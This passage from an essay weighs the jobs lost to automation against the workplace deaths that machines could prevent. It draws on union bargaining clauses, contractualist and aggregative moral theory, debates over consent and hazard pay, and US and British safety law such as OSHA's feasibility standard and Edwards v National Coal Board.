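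The American hotel workers' union, UNITE HERE, has gone further by bargaining over a procedure instead of particular machines. Its contracts require managers to give up to six months' notice of new technology and to negotiate before introducing it, according to Harrison (2026), in *UNITE HERE report shows workers can take on tech giants and win*. Employers must pay for training, and displaced workers get severance and a right to recall. These terms now cover about two-thirds of the union's members. Harrison's article summarizes the union's own report, so it does not establish whether members end up better off.

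Such clauses suit machines that change a job gradually. Six months' notice gives a housekeeper time to learn a new app, and a driver some time to look for work. When a machine would prevent deaths, the same six months' delay also allows deaths that neither side has to answer for. At the mine, with 100 drivers, the delay would allow about 0.008 expected deaths, valued at $114,000, which is a small loss compared with the layoffs the notice might soften. For a fleet of 10,000 heavy trucks on public roads, each with one driver, it would allow about four or five deaths, mostly of people not represented in the bargaining.

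## Whether lost jobs can outweigh a prevented death

A six-month notice period gives truck drivers time to look for work, but four or five people die on the roads in the meantime. Every calculation so far is based on the assumption that a large enough benefit to workers can justify such deaths. Many philosophers reject that assumption or accept it only under certain conditions.

An imaginary case makes their views easier to compare. An industry employs 10,000 people at a fatality rate of 20 per 100,000, a little above the rate for haul-truck drivers, so two workers die in an average year. Machines could do all the work at the same cost, so the owners would neither gain nor lose by installing them. Nobody outside the industry is in danger, and all 10,000 workers would lose their jobs. The case leaves out deaths caused by job loss, since including them would mean weighing lives against lives.

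If the industry would otherwise have kept going for 20 years, the machines avert 40 deaths, or one for every 250 jobs lost.

### Adding everything up

Under full aggregation, the decision-maker adds up all gains and losses, however small each person's share. Utilitarians do this with well-being and cost-benefit analysts with money. DOT values each prevented death at $14.2 million, so two deaths a year cost $28.4 million. If each displaced worker loses $100,000, the layoffs cost about $67 million a year when spread over 20 years at a 3 percent discount rate, so the workers as a group are better off keeping the jobs. If the average loss were below about $42,000, they would be better off with the machines.

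Full aggregation is hard to accept because it lets enough trivial benefits justify a death. At $14.2 million per death, saving 15 cents for each of 95 million households is enough. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, uses an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. The only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Under full aggregation, the combined annoyance of enough viewers outweighs his pain, yet hardly anyone thinks he should be left to suffer.

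Critics say this comes from treating many people as if they were one. Someone may sensibly accept a burden for a larger benefit to himself. But when Jones bears the burden and the viewers get the benefit, nobody enjoys the net gain. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, makes this objection to cost-benefit analysis of safety rules.

The objection to adding up job losses to outweigh a death is weaker than usual here, because the same 10,000 people hold the jobs and run the risk. If each of them would rather keep the dangerous job than lose it, adding up their preferences doesn't sacrifice one person to another. The objection has its usual force when the two groups differ, as with truck drivers and the families in nearby cars, or with today's miners and the people who would have replaced them.

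### Which losses are serious enough to count

On a compromise called the relevance view, many smaller losses can together outweigh a death, but only if each is serious enough to compare with a death. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, gives the example of a health service that can either save one young adult's life or prevent a lesser harm to many people. Voorhoeve holds that preventing enough cases of paraplegia would outweigh saving the life, but that preventing any number of mild headaches would not. Scanlon and Frances Kamm have defended similar positions.

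In an online survey of 532 people, 64 percent thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh saving one life, but that no number of headaches could. Another 31 percent would always save the life, and only 4 percent thought that enough of either could outweigh it. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey doesn't measure what the public thinks.

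Voorhoeve tests whether a loss counts against a prevented death by imagining that the person facing the loss must choose between protecting himself and saving a stranger's life. The loss counts if morality allows him to put himself first. Someone about to become paraplegic may spend his only resources on curing himself instead of saving the stranger, but someone about to get a headache may not.

Voorhoeve limits the argument to health, to certain outcomes and to harms with natural causes, so applying it to jobs is an extension. To try the test on jobs, suppose a driver could save a stranger's life by giving up his job for good. If he would find similar work within a month, refusing would be hard to defend. If he is 55 with no other trade and would probably lose his house and never work again, most people would admire the sacrifice but not blame him for refusing. On this reading, the loss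 of a livelihood can be weighed against a death, but an ordinary change of job cannot.

Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 workers would lose their livelihoods in this strong sense and the other 9,000 would soon find comparable work. The smaller losses would no longer count, leaving 25 livelihoods for each averted death instead of 250 jobs. Voorhoeve's view doesn't specify how many livelihoods would outweigh a death, but 25 to one is a much weaker case for keeping the jobs. If the firm could also find equivalent work for those 1,000, none of the remaining losses could outweigh the deaths, however many people changed jobs.

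People who lose their jobs can lose more than pay, because work can also give them skills, a sense of purpose and achievement, and company. Spencer (2022), in *Automation and Well-Being*, argues that a basic income (a regular payment to everyone) could replace the wage but not these other benefits. The German surveys of life satisfaction after job loss support this. A displaced worker's claim is therefore stronger, because money alone can't make up for the loss.

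But Spencer doesn't conclude that all jobs deserve protection. People with few options may come to accept degrading work, so their willingness to do it is poor evidence that it is good for them. Spencer wants machines to take over work that lacks meaning, and wants workers to have a say in how firms use the machines. A logger who is proud of a difficult skill therefore loses more to automation than a packer who repeats one movement all day, even if their pay is the same. But most people need good work rather than one particular job, so the loss shrinks if the next job is as good.

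Displaced workers lose very different amounts, which exposes a weakness that Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, found in the relevance view. To decide whether a loss is serious enough to count, we have to compare it with something. If we compare it with the most serious loss on the opposing side, equal amounts could be treated unequally. A worker's loss of $5,000 a year to the machines would count for nothing, because the opposing side includes deaths, while a technician's gain of $5,000 a year from them might count, because the opposing side includes only lost jobs.

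We could instead compare every loss with the most serious one on either side and ignore those that are too small by comparison, but this has a strange result too. Suppose a machine would spare 1,000 people a mild injury but end 50 livelihoods, and that ten mild injuries outweigh one lost livelihood and ten lost livelihoods outweigh one death. The injuries easily outweigh the livelihoods, so the method favors the machine. Now suppose the machine would also prevent a death. Mild injuries are too small to count beside a death, so we ignore them, and the 50 livelihoods outweigh the one death. The method now rejects the machine because it would also save a life.

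Mann's *The relevance view* defends and extends that view in reply to Tomlin. Even if the defense succeeds, the view seems more useful for excluding trivial harms than for settling close cases.

### The strongest complaint, before and after

Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, compares individuals' complaints instead of totals. An action is wrong if it would break rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a rule only on their own behalf, and it is unreasonable to object if every alternative would burden someone else much more. The person with the strongest complaint therefore usually wins. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing a man named Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's complaint is far stronger than that of any one of the ten million, so killing him is wrong under contractualism.

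When death is only a risk, it is less clear whose complaint is strongest. Contractualists who judge before the event, such as Johann Frick, discount each person's complaint by the chance that the harm will happen to him. Each of the 10,000 workers can complain about a 0.02 percent risk of death a year, or about 1 in 250 over 20 years. Automation would remove that risk, but he would be certain to lose his job. At DOT's value, avoiding the risk is worth $2,840 a year to him, less than half the yearly cost of a $100,000 loss. His complaint about losing the job is therefore stronger, and on this view the industry should keep its workers.

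Contractualists who judge complaints by how things turn out reason that somebody will almost certainly die, even though nobody yet knows who. That person's complaint is the full harm of death. No single worker's job loss is as bad, and contractualists don't add up the complaints of 10,000 people. On this view, the industry should install the machines even if a million jobs were at stake.

The two answers come from the same facts, because a death can be nearly certain in a group even when it is unlikely for each member. The table uses a fatality rate of 20 throughout and assumes the accidents are independent.

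| Workers | Years | Risk to each worker | Expected deaths | Chance that at least one dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.02% | 0.02 | 2% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.4% | 0.4 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.02% | 2 | 86% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.4% | 40 | Almost 100% |

Endörfer proposes that a death is foreseeable, and so counts in full, when each of n people faces a risk of about 1/n. The industry with 10,000 workers passes this threshold within a year, while a mine with 100 workers doesn't reach it in 20 years. If the mine may therefore discount the risk, a regulator would have to automate the whole industry, but the managers of each mine could keep their drivers. The right answer seems unlikely to depend on how many workers the decision-maker is responsible for.

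Steuwer discusses softening this by discounting the complaint of whoever turns out worst off by the chance that nobody is harmed. At the mine, that person's complaint would be about a third as strong as a full complaint against death. This is still much stronger than a complaint about one lost job, so the mine would have to automate too.

The bigger problem with judging after the event is that it forbids too much. Airplane parts occasionally fall on people who never fly, and a person badly injured that way has a stronger complaint than any passenger who would have to stay home. Judging after the event would therefore rule out air travel, which most contractualists don't want to ban. Work raises the same problem, because almost every job kills someone eventually. If the 10,000 displaced workers moved to jobs with the average fatality rate of 3.3 per 100,000 workers a year, about seven of them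 would die at work over 20 years. Whichever option the industry chose, someone could then object that it led to their death. Scanlon allows numbers to count when the harms on both sides are similar in seriousness, and 40 deaths against seven would favor the machines.

Steuwer takes a position between the two. He describes a dust cloud that will kill exactly one of forty million Californians, the one with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that person is, but the predisposition already determines who will die, so Steuwer counts that person's complaint as one against certain death. If a roulette wheel picked the victim at random instead, each person would have a complaint only against a tiny risk of death.

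At work, this would mean treating some diseases differently from accidents. A miner whose lungs were always going to fail in heavy dust has a complaint at full strength, while the complaint of a driver who might roll his truck is discounted because a rollover is unlikely. Diseases usually depend on both susceptibility and luck, and few tests can separate the two, so the distinction is hard to apply. But it gives contractualists who care about individual risk a reason to be stricter about dust than about trucks.

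Compensation may bring the two camps closer together. Endörfer argues that judging before the event can't explain why an injured person should get full compensation, since his complaint was only about a small risk. On that approach, a worker's family could be told that his hazard pay was compensation enough. Judging after the event allows a compromise, in which a dangerous but valuable activity may continue if its victims are properly compensated. The dispute hardly affects displaced workers. Their loss is certain, so it isn't discounted for being unlikely, and contractualists of both kinds have reason to compensate them in full.

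### Whether the workers consented

The argument for keeping the jobs depends heavily on what the workers would choose. They took the jobs, and judging by the figures above, most would keep them, so a manager who automates "for their own good" would be overruling them.

MacCarthy's *A Review of Some Normative and Conceptual Issues in Occupational Safety* (1982) doubts that taking a dangerous job is much of a choice. People who hang glide seek out danger because mastering it is part of the pleasure, but a worker who breathes toxic fumes gains nothing from the hazard itself. Most people have to work, the available jobs may all be dangerous, and workers often have poor information. Dorman and Boden's *Risk without reward* also rejects the claim that higher wages fully compensate workers for the risks they face.

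If a driver took a dangerous job because nothing else nearby pays enough to live on, his consent gives his employer little moral excuse. But taking the job away leaves him with the options he had already rejected. Bad alternatives are therefore a reason to improve the alternatives or make the job safer, but not by themselves a reason to eliminate it.

Poor information is different, because a worker who knew the truth might leave. In the case of the 10,000 workers, ignorance would have to be severe to change the outcome, because the break-even fatality rate for a $100,000 loss is at least 47, more than twice the actual rate of 20. An employer could largely settle whether workers consent to the risk by publishing it and offering a payment to anyone who leaves.

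A worker's consent shows only that the risk is acceptable to him. MacCarthy treats whether society should tolerate the predictable deaths as a separate question. A worker who drives also can't consent on behalf of other road users.

Hughes (2018), in *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb*, goes further and argues that even informed consent and extra pay often do not justify the risk. He relies on the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle that an intended harm is harder to justify than a merely foreseen one, even if the harm is a means to a good end. Hughes describes a couple on vacation who pay a courier 50 percent extra to drive truffles up a mountain in a storm. The courier's only reason to go is the extra money, which he gets for facing the danger, so Hughes concludes that both the courier and the couple intend the risk as a means. If a clinic hires the courier to bring urgent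 medical supplies, he may be going to help the patients and accepting the danger as a side effect.

Hughes concludes that employers normally shouldn't offer a dangerous job if hazard pay is the only reason to choose it over a safer one. Under this rule, gems that people want only as status symbols might have to stay in the ground. Logging, farming and transportation can continue because people need what they produce. Hughes also makes an exception for workers who need the extra pay to survive.

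The courier may not intend the danger. He would be delighted if the storm cleared and the couple still paid the bonus, which suggests that the danger is a drawback for him and not his means of earning the money. Hughes could answer that the couple offered the bonus only because of the danger.

Even if Hughes is right, the argument gives little support for automating away many people's livelihoods. Hughes objects to a dangerous job when the worker has a safer alternative that is just as good apart from the hazard pay, and such a worker loses little by moving. Workers who have no such alternative, or who value the work itself, would lose the most, and Hughes is more willing to allow their jobs.

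### Exposing people to a risk a machine could take

An employer who sends a worker into danger when a machine could do the job may still be wronging that worker. Hughes argues that employers can't justify leaving out an expensive safety measure by paying workers more. In Hughes's view, they may consider its cost only if workers need hazard pay to meet basic needs, if the benefit is so small that workers wouldn't care about it, or if the cost would destroy a socially necessary industry.

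This is a strong argument for collision alarms, better roads and dust controls. It is weaker for driverless trucks, which protect the driver by eliminating his job. A worker who agrees to do without an alarm gives up safety for extra pay, but one who objects to being replaced is trying to keep his livelihood. Managers have a much better answer to the charge that they used the driver as a mere means if they have already adopted every protection that lets him keep his job.

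The answer may also depend on whether causing a loss is worse than allowing one. Keating points out that American law generally forbids people to expose others to unreasonable risks but doesn't require them to rescue strangers. If the industry causes the 10,000 layoffs but only fails to prevent the two deaths a year, this distinction favors keeping the jobs.

The same deaths can weigh differently against job losses depending on who decides. A mining company owns the trucks, designs the roads and sends the drivers out, so a death in the pit is closer to a harm it imposes than to one it fails to prevent. Failing to prevent deaths better describes a government that declines to subsidize logging machines. A government that bans driverless trucks to protect jobs is actively blocking something that might save people.

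A layoff could be described as withdrawing a benefit or as inflicting a harm. Keating gives priority to avoiding harm because death, disease and disability take away the basic powers people need to pursue any goal. Losing a job usually doesn't do that, though years without work may, so on this account reducing a serious physical risk comes before protecting pay. The withdrawn-benefit description has a weakness, because people take out mortgages, settle in remote towns and learn skills useful at only one firm, expecting the job to last.

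Keating's priority applies only to significant risks, since nobody could avoid every small one. OSHA treats one additional death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as clearly significant. An annual fatality rate of 20 per 100,000 workers comes to nine deaths per 1,000 over that period. The average American job, at 3.3 per 100,000, comes to about 1.5, so by this measure it also carries a significant risk.

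Even a significant risk can sometimes be justified, but Keating argues in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm* that this takes a gain of comparable value, not merely a larger sum of money. Cheaper ore probably isn't such a gain, but a livelihood might be, especially when the person at risk is the one earning it.

### What the law already requires

American law partly supports those who refuse to trade lives for jobs. For toxic materials and harmful physical agents, section 6(b)(5) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the government to set the standard that best ensures, "to the extent feasible," that no employee suffers a material impairment of health. Textile companies argued that a limit on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease, also had to pass a cost-benefit test. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *American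 Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). According to Justia's summary, the Court read "feasible" as "capable of being done" and held that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration did not need to compare costs and benefits.

The commission that hears employers' appeals against OSHA citations (OSHRC) had required costs to be weighed against benefits when deciding whether safety controls were economically feasible. In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), it acknowledged that the Supreme Court's reading of "feasible" rules this out.

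Cost still matters, but only when it exceeds what an industry can afford. Senator Peter Dominick feared that the original bill could close every business in the country, so Congress added the reference to feasibility. Masur and Posner, who want agencies to count job losses, argue that requiring as much safety as an industry can afford has no sound basis in moral theory. Keating defends this requirement as a way to give safety priority without giving it infinite weight.

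Feasibility depends on whether the industry can bear the cost of a limit, not on how many jobs it eliminates. OSHA could in principle set a dust limit so low that only machines could work in the dustiest areas, and if the industry could afford the machines, the layoffs alone would not make the limit infeasible. In most industries that is a long way off, because robots still cost far more than workers for nearly all tasks. Section 6(b)(5) also doesn't cover crashes and falls, which cause most of the deaths in the census of fatal injuries.

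British law allows more weighing but favors safety. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a court considered whether the Board was liable for the death of a miner, Mr. Edwards, when part of an underground roadway collapsed on him. The law required mine owners to secure their roadways unless this was not "reasonably practicable." The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and escapes liability only if he proves a "gross disproportion" between them.

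Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has long cited *Edwards v National Coal Board* for the rule that employers must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that the case was a personal-injury claim and predates the 1974 act that governs workplace safety today.

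Whether this rule could oblige a firm to automate depends on whose sacrifice counts. Asquith's list covers what the owner gives up. In the case of the 10,000 workers, the owner gives up nothing because the machines cost the same as the people. Read literally, the rule would require him to install them. The result would change if a court added the workers' lost pay. At Britain's value of around $3 million per death, two deaths a year come to $6 million, and the layoffs cost $67 million, about 11 times as much. The regulator suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers in evidence to an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, so 11 would probably count as grossly disproportionate.

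No British court appears to have ruled on whether lost jobs can outweigh a prevented death. The nearest thing to a duty to automate is in the Manual Handling Operations Regulations 1992, which require employers to avoid hazardous lifting by hand so far as is reasonably practicable. Official guidance suggests automating or mechanizing the task as one way to do this. The rule mostly concerns parts of jobs, so an employer can usually comply without dismissing anyone.

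American regulators have occasionally protected workers' health and pay together. The cotton dust standard required employers to guarantee the wages of workers who were moved to other jobs because they couldn't wear a respirator. The Supreme Court set aside the wage guarantee because OSHA had not explained how it served health and safety. A lower court upheld a similar guarantee of up to 18 months for workers exposed to lead. Since the 1969 mine safety law, coal miners with signs of black lung have had the right to move to a less dusty job without a pay cut. None of these rules covers workers who lose their jobs to automation, because they apply only to workers whom an employer moves away from a hazard.
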